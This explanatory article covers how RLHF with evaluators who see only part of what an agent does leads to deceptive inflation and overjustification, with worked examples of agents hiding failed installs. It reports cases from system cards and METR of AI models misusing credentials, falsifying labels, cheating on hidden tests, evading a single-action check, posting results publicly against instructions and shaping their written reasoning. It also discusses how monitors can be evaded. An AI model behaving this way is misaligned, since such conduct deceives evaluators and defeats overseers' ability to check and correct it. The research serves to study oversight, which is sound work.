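At the end of a run, the evaluator has a record $y$, the sequence of her observations. From it she forms a belief $B(\tau \mid y)$, the probability she assigns to trajectory $\tau$ having produced the record. She may use Bayes' rule or a worse method, because the model requires only that the probabilities add up to 1. She values a record at the average return of the trajectories that may have produced it, weighted by her belief. When she compares two records, she follows the Boltzmann formula with these averages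 in place of the true returns.

### From the evaluator's choices to the agent's goal

Suppose that observations are deterministic, so that each state always produces the same observation. Each trajectory $\tau$ then leaves a definite record $y(\tau)$, and its apparent return is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid y(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

If $P$ is the probability that the evaluator prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$, the Boltzmann formula gives

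$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,\big(G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau')\big)$$

Ordinary RLHF fits a return function $\hat G$ to the evaluator's choices on the assumption that she saw the trajectories themselves, so it sets the same log-odds equal to $\beta(\hat G(\tau) - \hat G(\tau'))$. With unlimited data it learns every $P$ exactly, and the only functions that fit are $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Training on the fitted function therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ under the policy, instead of $J(\pi)$. This means that the return is averaged over the trajectories the evaluator believes the policy produced instead of those it actually produced.

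The derivation needs deterministic observations because noise would give the same pair of trajectories different records on different occasions. The evaluator's choice frequency would then be an average of several Boltzmann probabilities, and its log-odds would not equal the average of their log-odds. The derivation also needs a reward model that can score whole trajectories, since $G_{\text{obs}}$ is not always a sum of rewards for individual states, even when $G$ is. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

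### How a worse policy can look better

For any trajectory, the overestimation error and the underestimation error are

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\ G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

At most one of them is positive, so $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$ for every trajectory. Averaging over the trajectories of a policy gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

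Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, for which they take the truly optimal one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference policy.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference policy.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates them in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (2024) with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. If he sweeps the dirt under the couch, the house looks cleaner than it is. If he takes detours through the living room so that his parents see him with the broom, they learn that he is working, but the work takes longer and he disturbs them. The second term comes from psychology, where the overjustification effect is the loss of a person's own motivation once an outside reward replaces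 it.

Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be one that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof starts from the assumption that $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than $\pi^*$ and a lower $J$, so the difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. That difference equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, so $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must have a higher $\bar E^+$, a lower $\bar E^-$, or both. A higher $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation. A lower $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

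Because of ties, the theorem excludes policies that are optimal by both measures. If $\pi^*$ looked exactly as good as $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ could have a higher $\bar E^+$ without a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, and neither definition would apply.

The argument about errors holds for any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse. It does not depend on the Boltzmann formula or on the agent seeing the whole state. The Boltzmann formula and the deterministic observations matter only for the earlier step, which shows that RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

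Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound. Write $\Delta(\pi)$ for the evaluation error $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$. Then

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \ \ge\ J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})$$

The evaluation error therefore rises by the loss in true return plus the gain in apparent return, so it rises by at least as much as the true return falls.

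Neither error by itself means that training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the selected policy is better than it looks but still not the best available, because the best action looks the same as a disastrous one. In another case, the selected policy is worse than it looks but is still optimal.

### Hiding a failed installation

Their two main examples involve an agent that installs software by typing commands, while the evaluator sees only a log of the output. In the first, the agent can install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which always works and is worth 1. It may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. Success has probability $p$ and is worth 10, and failure is worth −5. The log always shows a successful installation, and it shows a failed one unless the agent has added an instruction that discards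 error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so they are worth even less, $-5-r$.

If the log shows a successful driver installation and nothing after it, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error, for a return of $-4-r$. If the evaluator gives the second explanation probability $p_H$, the apparent return is $1 - p_H(5+r)$ in both cases. The following table uses $p = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and $p_H = 0.5$.

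| Policy after installing the drivers | True return $J$ | Apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ | $\bar E^+$ | $\bar E^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy is to log errors, but discarding them looks better to the evaluator by 1, so RLHF trains the agent to discard them. This is deceptive inflation, since the evaluator's average overestimate of the agent's performance rises from 0 to 1.5.

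The two installation policies differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure has a return of −4, and a silent log has an apparent return of $1 - p_H(5+r)$. Training therefore favours discarding errors whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is 5/6, where the two policies look equally good, the kind of tie the theorem excludes. An evaluator who thinks 80% of silent logs conceal a failure is still too trusting, because she rates a silent log at −3.8, slightly above a failure she can see. If she disliked concealment more and $r$ were 5, any suspicion above 50% would be enough.

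Making the evaluator more suspicious solves the problem here only because CUDA is worth attempting. When $p$ is below 1/3, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, but RLHF doesn't select that policy for any value of $p_H$. Trying to install CUDA and discarding any error always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because a success is visible and a failure leaves the same log as stopping.

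Suppose $p = 0.1$ and $r = 1$. If the evaluator's $p_H$ is below 5/6, training produces an agent that discards errors. If $p_H = 0.9$, it produces an agent that attempts the installation and logs the probable failure, for an average return of −2.5. Stopping would have returned 1, but she would have rated it at −4.4 because it looks like a concealed failure. The attempt is overjustification because it removes an underestimate of 5.4, making her estimate of the policy exactly right, but lowers the true return by 3.5.

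Li and colleagues say that an agent that exploits partial observability in this way gains a "deceptive advantage". That term is too broad for what their bound covers. In the case just described, the evaluation error rises by 5.4, from −5.4 to 0, but this does not lead the evaluator to believe anything false.

### Paying to show a success

In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then try to install the numerical library NumPy. A successful NumPy installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. By default the log records only errors, so a success produces the same log as not trying. A verbose setting also logs successes, but the evaluator dislikes reading the long output, which reduces the value of a success to $5 - r$. When the log confirms Python and shows nothing else, the evaluator assigns probability $p_D$ to the agent having successfully installed NumPy with the default setting.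 The next table again uses $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, and leaves out the value of installing Python, which is the same in every row.

| Policy after installing Python | True return | Apparent return if $p_D = 0.1$ | Apparent return if $p_D = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy, default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The default installation is the best policy, but it never looks best. When it succeeds, it leaves the same log as stopping, and when it fails, it leaves an error message. The choice is therefore between stopping and verbose logging, and RLHF selects verbose logging if

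$$p_D < \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

which is 0.3 here. With $p_D = 0.1$, the agent gives up 0.5 of true return to prove that it has done the work. The proof removes an average underestimate of 2.25, so this is overjustification. With $p_D = 0.9$, the agent does nothing, and the evaluator rates the silence at 4.5. This is deceptive inflation.

Doing nothing also meets the formal definition of overjustification in the second case, because the average underestimate falls from 0.25 to 0 and the true return falls from 2 to 0. The agent has not justified anything, but the definition does not require it to have given up return in order to inform the evaluator.

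On the podcast AXRP, Emmons describes overjustification as a trade-off between good results and good information rather than a new danger. He adds that the same pressure gives the agent a reason to correct the evaluator when she underrates its work. Daniel Filan, the host, compares overjustification to costly signalling in economics, in which someone gives something up to prove a quality that others cannot see. Emmons replies that the loss falls on a different party. A job applicant gives up something of his own to send the signal, whereas the agent's training objective rises and the evaluator bears the loss.

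Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds in simulations with $p = 0.5$. They varied $r$ and the evaluator's belief, fitted a reward model to a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities, and computed the best policy under the fitted model. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from discarding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent used verbose logging although the formula predicted it would stop.

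The form of the reward model, which gave each state a reward, may explain the four exceptions. No set of state rewards can reproduce $G_{\text{obs}}$ in the NumPy example. A logged NumPy failure lowers the apparent return by 1 if the agent has skipped Python, but by $1 + 5p_D$ if the agent has installed it, because the error then also rules out a silent success. State rewards make the two reductions equal, and a compromise between them would tend to undervalue stopping.

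These simulations test the algebra and the training procedure. The simulated evaluator follows the model by construction, so the simulations provide no evidence about how people rate agents.

An agent may also conceal or reveal things it did not cause, as another of the paper's examples shows. Suppose a run starts in either a bad state worth −10 or a good state worth 1, which look the same to the evaluator, and ends in a neutral state that she recognises. From the bad state, the agent can go directly to the neutral state or pass through the good one first, which adds 1. The detour is better, with a return of −9 instead of −10. But it also reveals the bad start, because only a run that started in the bad state can take two steps to reach the neutral one. The direct route looks the same to the evaluator as a run that started in the good state. If she thinks both starts equally likely in that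 case, she rates the direct route at −4.5 and the detour at −9, so RLHF teaches the agent to take the direct route and hide the bad start.

With the signs reversed, the direct route has a true return of 10 and an apparent return of 4.5, while the detour has 9 for both. The agent then takes the detour, giving up 1 unit of true return to show the evaluator its good luck.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

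All of these failures require the evaluator to hold beliefs that do not fit the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$ if she knows $\pi$, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. After seeing a record, she then assigns each trajectory its true probability given that record. Averaging these probabilities over all the records that the policy produces gives the policy's own distribution of trajectories, whose average return is $J(\pi)$. She may still misjudge individual runs, but her errors average to zero.

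The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic and does not use the result elsewhere. The evaluator would need to know the exact policy, and she could then calculate its expected return without observing anything. People use RLHF because they cannot make this calculation for the policies they train.

Training also changes the policy, so a belief that was correct when the evaluator gave her feedback may be wrong afterwards. In the CUDA example with $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, an untrained agent might stop after installing the drivers in half of its runs and attempt CUDA with error messages discarded in the other half. Of every 100 runs, 50 stop, 25 succeed visibly and 25 fail silently. One third of the silent logs therefore come from failed runs, and an evaluator who has worked this out sets $p_H$ to 1/3. Since 1/3 is below the threshold of 5/6, training on her feedback produces an agent that always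 attempts CUDA and discards errors. Every silent log now comes from a failed run. Under her old belief the policy is worth 5, but its true return is 3.

Filan describes this on AXRP as an equilibrium problem. The evaluator's beliefs shape the agent, and they are correct only if they match the agent they produce. The agent will go out of its way to prove its honesty if she expects deception, and will deceive her if she doesn't. Emmons says he and his co-authors considered modeling this as a game in which the evaluator takes the resulting policy into account when choosing how to form her beliefs.

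In the CUDA example, whether such a choice helps depends on $p$. With $p = 0.5$, an evaluator who commits to a suspicion above 5/6 gets the best policy. The agent logs its errors, so silent logs no longer occur and she never sees evidence against her belief. With $p = 0.1$, the same commitment makes the agent attempt the pointless installation, while a weaker suspicion makes it discard errors. Revising her belief after training would not solve this problem. If the agent discards errors, she learns that a silent log always means failure, and the next round of training teaches the agent to log them.

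Correct reasoning also cannot make up for missing evidence about a particular run. Emmons gives the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. The evaluator may have well-calibrated beliefs about what such robots do, but she cannot tell whether this one washed the dishes, so her feedback is the same either way. The robot could bring her a clean plate as evidence, at the risk of dropping it.

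### Choices, messages and the agent's own view

The Boltzmann formula lets the RLHF algorithm learn the evaluator's estimates perfectly, so any remaining problems come from the estimates. Because this assumption favors RLHF, Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their model.

Results in practice will plausibly be at least as bad, though the paper does not prove it. An evaluator's errors in choosing could offset her errors in belief. But the paper gives an example where no way of choosing leads to the best policy. An agent has three actions. The best one usually produces an outcome that looks the same as the second action's, but occasionally it produces the third action's outcome, which looks different. The evaluator's choices cannot separate outcomes that look the same. If her choices favour the shared appearance, the second action produces it most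 reliably, and if they favour the other appearance, the third action does. Training favours stopping over the default NumPy installation for the same reason.

People may also judge more than the return of the run they are evaluating. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affected their preferences. For example, a rater may prefer a risky path because she assumes that the agent can repeat it without error and will act optimally afterwards. If she is wrong, training on her preference may make the agent worse. She can make this mistake even if she has seen the whole trajectory, because it concerns what the agent will do later. Lang and colleagues' model does not cover this case because its evaluator has beliefs only about what has already happened.

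The model also simplifies by assuming that the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the environment. The agent can influence them by changing that state, for example by discarding an error message, but it cannot send her a report. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures their owner that they are growing, but they leave such cases out.

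The theorem would still hold if the state included the agent's latest message, because it allows the evaluator to have any beliefs. But it would give her little guidance on how she should interpret the message. The right interpretation depends on what an agent with these incentives would say in other states, including those in which it has something to hide.

The assumption that the agent sees everything matters less. Filan suggests on AXRP that the results would probably extend to an agent that sees only somewhat more than the evaluator. The proof supports this, because it compares the average errors of two policies and doesn't depend on what information those policies use. To extend it, we only need to define $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ as the best of the policies that the agent can follow with the information it has.

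### Whether the inflation is deceptive

Lang and colleagues base their use of "deceptive" on Park and colleagues' definition of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The increase in $\bar E^+$ represents the false beliefs, and the increase in $J_{\text{obs}}$ represents the other outcome. Neither condition refers to anything inside the agent. Ward and colleagues, who define deception in causal models of games, also require intention. An agent that discards error messages because training has reinforced the habit meets Park and colleagues' definition. It meets Ward and colleagues' definition only if it also intends to give the evaluator a false belief, and the model doesn't specify whether it does.

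Emmons explains on AXRP that he and his co-authors deliberately left the agent's mental processes out of their definition of deception. They wanted it to cover an agent that learns by trial and error to give people worse beliefs, whether or not the agent can reason about what people believe. But the definition could also count a robot as deceptive when it only opens a refrigerator door, if the evaluator for some odd reason concludes that it has cleaned the house. Emmons replies that the definition fits ordinary usage best when the policy comes from an optimisation process. Training would favour door-opening only if the evaluator's mistaken belief earned the robot higher ratings, and in that case the word "deceptive" seems more apt.

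The choice of reference policy also affects what counts as deceptive. An agent that stands still leaves people knowing less than one that reads them the telephone directory, but few would call it deceptive for that. The definition avoids labeling it deceptive on those grounds by counting only errors about the return and by comparing the agent with one that does the task as well as possible. Filan points out that if the ideal agent would keep people unusually well informed as a by-product of its work, an ordinary agent may still count as deceptive merely because it tells them less.

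The authors considered letting users of the definition choose their own reference policy, but decided that a poor choice could change the definition's meaning too much. Emmons also believed that the theorem would fail if users could choose, and the NumPy example with $p_D = 0.1$ confirms this. In that example, RLHF selects verbose logging, which is not optimal. However, verbose logging has a higher true return and a lower overestimate than stopping, so it exhibits neither failure relative to stopping.

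Both software examples count as deceptive inflation, though the agents behave differently. The agent that discards its error messages takes a step whose only effect is to keep a failure out of the log. The agent that skips NumPy does nothing, and the evaluator misreads a gap in the log that an honest agent would also have left. For someone deciding whether to trust the ratings, the two are equally harmful if the overestimates are equal. But intention matters for predicting what the agent will do after the evaluator improves her view. An agent that discards errors out of trained habit may keep doing so when the log starts to record it, and her ratings can then correct the habit. An agent that aims to give her a false belief has a reason to look for another way to do it.

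## Where evaluators see less than the agent

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which looked closer to success. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) cites this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators.

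The state here is the three-dimensional position of the hand and the object. The evaluator sees only a two-dimensional clip, in which a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look nearly the same. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

The evaluators also saw very little of the training. To teach another simulated robot a backflip, people made about 900 comparisons in under an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions. A reward model scored the rest. Showing people more clips would make up for the small sample, but the false grasp would have looked just as good in more clips from the same angle.

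### Raters with the evidence but little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach language models to mislead people without anyone intending it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly a little shorter than a word) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, who could read the passage, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

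| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chat ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

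Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The raters of the passage questions had all the evidence they needed. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so more time with the same passage can lead to the right verdict. The raters' errors were therefore due to limited time or skill. The study doesn't show how much each contributed, because it varied neither the time limit nor the raters' ability.

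The programming task also involved missing observations, but during training. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of 34 on average. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests. It agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A program that passes two simple tests is more likely to pass the others, but no one can tell from those two results whether it does. The model trained on this reward then misled people who could see the whole program.

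The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote on the spot. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops, so raters relied on tests even more. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

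Many studies of AI agents don't show whether anyone could have reached the right verdict from the record the evaluator saw, so their results don't separate errors caused by missing observations from errors caused by the evaluator's limited skill or time.

### Settings where the evaluator sees enough

Full observation is a reasonable assumption in some settings. In chess, the position and the list of moves so far make up the whole state, and every spectator can see them. A beginner may not know whether a move is good, but only because she lacks skill, and she can still see who won.

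Formally checked proofs are a similar case. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference, and a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the prover found it, so nothing outside the checker's view can change the verdict. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what she meant. The backflip is close to this case too, since anyone who watches the clip sees the flip. A viewer doesn't see the forces in the robot's joints, but she doesn't need to, because an evaluator needs to see only the part of the state on which the return depends.

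The settings in the following table fail this test.

| Setting | State | Agent's view | Evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on camera | Positions of robot and objects in space | Sensor readings, which in a simulator can include exact positions | A flat picture from one angle |
| Assistant with browsing and tools | The pages, files and accounts it used, and any changes to them | Retrieved pages and tool outputs | The answer in the chat window |
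| Long software task | How the program behaves on every input, and how the agent produced it | Code, error messages and its own commands | Test results or a summary |
| Step-by-step approval | The whole sequence of actions and where it leads | Its own history, as far as it retains it | One proposed action |
| Work split among agents | What all the agents did and told one another | Its own part and the messages it received | The combined result |
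| Effects after the judgement | Everything that follows from the work | The work, including any shortcuts in it | The finished product on the day |
| Reasoning behind an answer | Whatever influenced the answer | All intermediate results, written or not | Written reasoning, or none |

### Behind the chat window

Lang and colleagues use ChatGPT's ability to browse the web to motivate their model of RLHF. The agent reads the pages, while the user reads only the answer and can rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to use these ratings for training. Lang and colleagues give coding assistants as a second example, since they do much of their work in the background.

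If an answer misreports a page, it reads as fluently as an accurate one, so the user can't spot the error from the text alone. She also can't tell what caused it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content because its abilities fall short, from deception, in which a false belief benefits the system that induced it. A single false sentence may be either. The user can often open the page and check, so she is limited by time as much as by what she can see. But she can't do this if the agent read or changed something that the answer doesn't mention.

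OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes examples from simulations of the company's own coding work. In one, a user asked Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a service's secret credential and used it to read messages. A user who received only the diagnosis would not have known about this, but OpenAI found the case because an automated monitor received the whole trajectory.

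Researchers can also build an environment in which they know the true state and then check what the agent tells people. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research did this with a simulated research task, described in the system card. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections. Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence of good behaviour, because it had little time for testing and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

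### Long software tasks

An agent can work on a software task for hours, and evaluators rarely read every command it runs. They usually rely on tests that the agent can't see, or on the agent's own summary. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the limits of hidden tests when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

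Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate of Sol's ability depends heavily on how one counts these attempts.

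| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An evaluator who saw only the scores would have counted every successful cheat as a success. METR could examine the runs and the model's raw reasoning, so it could correct for the cheating it found. But even a complete record of a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. The hospital's evaluator faced the same problem with untreated patients, because nobody observed how they would have done with treatment.

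Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes the model would never have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it always would have. Discarding them assumes the affected runs resemble the others, and it leaves several informative long tasks without data. The 11.3-hour figure is a safe lower bound only if METR caught all the cheating, because an undetected cheat still counts as a success. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

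METR found the overtness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. An evaluator would see the same record from a model that behaves well and one that hides its misbehaviour perfectly. METR thinks that nobody can tell these two apart in a traditional pre-release evaluation without deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

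### Single steps, several agents and later effects

Many safeguards for AI agents check one action at a time. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer list and, an hour later, asks to send a file to an outside address. Each request may be reasonable, and an approver who sees only the second may let the list leave the company.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures of this kind in an internal model that works autonomously for long periods. In one case, an automatic check blocked the model while it was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then continued in a way the check did not detect. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, but the check covered only single actions.

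OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. It then replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The post gives no percentages, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI also changed several safeguards together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from monitoring the whole trajectory. OpenAI has since restored limited access.

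The agent can also lose information it once had. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions helped them follow those instructions. An evaluator who can see the original request may have relevant information that the agent has lost.

When several agents share a task, each may see only part of the work. A lead agent that assigns work and collects the results is itself an evaluator with a partial view, and the person it reports to sees even less. That person may receive one clean report that combines careful and careless work. Little evidence has been published about this setting. METR mentions that the incidents OpenAI reported to it included attempts by Sol to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. The Astra system card describes a test that agents pass if they find a message board containing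 unauthorised instructions and ignore the instructions. Neither case shows how often evaluators of shared work make mistakes.

Some consequences appear only after the evaluator has given her verdict. If she judges a run at step $k$, the return splits into two parts:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t \le k} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{t > k} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

She can observe events that bear on the first sum but must predict the second. The agent can't observe the future either, so it has an advantage only if it knows something about the work that helps predict what follows, such as a shortcut in a program that will fail when more people use it.

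OpenAI's post contains a small example of a delayed effect. Its long-running model was told to share benchmark results only inside the company, but it got around restrictions and submitted them to the benchmark's public site. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a competitor's model. The effect was harmless and perhaps even useful to the contest, but withdrawing the submission didn't undo it. Someone who assessed the incident that day would have missed most of what followed.

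### Reasoning that the evaluator can only partly read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can give an evaluator evidence about why a model did something, which its actions alone may not reveal. For instance, if a model performs badly on a test, its answers may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

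A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its thinking. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls it a fragile opportunity for oversight and separates two reasons why a model might write its reasoning down. The model may need to, because the task is too hard to do without intermediate notes, or it may only tend to. An evaluator can rely on the written reasoning more when the model needs it for the task, because further training could change a tendency.

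*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a human can follow the text) from faithfulness (whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning). An AI monitor might follow text that a person can't, so the paper treats its human-based measure as a lower bound on what monitors in general could do. But when unfaithful reasoning leaves out the consideration that decided the answer, even a more capable reader won't find it in the text.

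*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that ordinary training rewards good answers but doesn't reward a model for keeping details that only a monitor would need. It reports that additional training can make the model's reasoning more informative to monitors.

A model's architecture may also affect how much its evaluator can see. A looped language model runs its text through the same layers several times, so it does more computation for each word it writes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse when they received only a model's actions and final answers than when they could also read its reasoning. In several examples from a small model, more loops led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned a cue from the prompt, though the reasoning still linked the answer to the cue. The paper presents these as selected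 illustrations, not as evidence of intentional concealment.

Astra uses looped layers too, and Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Astra's greater control over its written reasoning worries OpenAI, among other changes, but the company says it is quite confident that its architectural changes do not explain that control.

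### One monitor with three views

The Astra system card reports an experiment that comes closer than most to separating the effect of missing observations from that of a monitor's limited skill. Astra performed a task, and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had gamed its reward. OpenAI used the same monitor throughout but varied whether it saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. The monitor's score is the share of true cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears.

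The monitor did substantially better when it could read the agent's reasoning, with or without the actions, than when it saw only the actions. The monitor was the same in each case, so the difference must come from what it could see. A wider view may add information, or it may make information that was already there easier to find. For example, a skilled programmer might discover from the code alone that an agent has special-cased the tests, but anyone could easily learn this from a note in the reasoning that says so.

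*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) provides a way to express this. It compares a real monitor with an ideal one that makes the best possible use of the same view. Let $a$ be the real monitor's accuracy and $\alpha$ the ideal monitor's. The real monitor's error rate is then

$$1 - a = (1 - \alpha) + (\alpha - a)$$

The first term measures missing information, because it is the error that remains even with perfect skill, and the second measures limited skill. OpenAI's experiment shows how $a$ changes with the view but not how much of the change comes from each term. Blackwell's theorem provides a partial check. The full view contains both narrower ones, so an ideal monitor would never do worse with it. If a real monitor does worse with the full view, the cause is limited skill.

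OpenAI's review of individual cases found both kinds of error. Astra scored lower than Sol on the reasoning-only test mostly because it wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers on average, but the reasoning gave apparently independent grounds for each answer. The experimenters could detect the influence because they had runs with and without the change, while a monitor with the reasoning from only one run had little evidence of it.

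The monitor itself caused other errors. On one set of coding tasks, it raised false alarms because Sol's reasoning mentioned workarounds that Sol had tried only temporarily. In a test of whether the agent had asked for consent, the monitor sometimes failed to track whether approval came before the action. In other runs of the same test, the user approved in a later message that the reasoning-only monitor never received.

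When the monitor had access only to the models' actions, it scored higher on Astra than on Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, since Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers that it had used a hint. But on a task with instructions to secretly leak confidential figures, the monitor scored higher on Astra because Astra hid the figures more clumsily.

OpenAI also tested how well its models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The more control a model has over its written reasoning, the less an evaluator can rely on it as evidence of what produced the answer.

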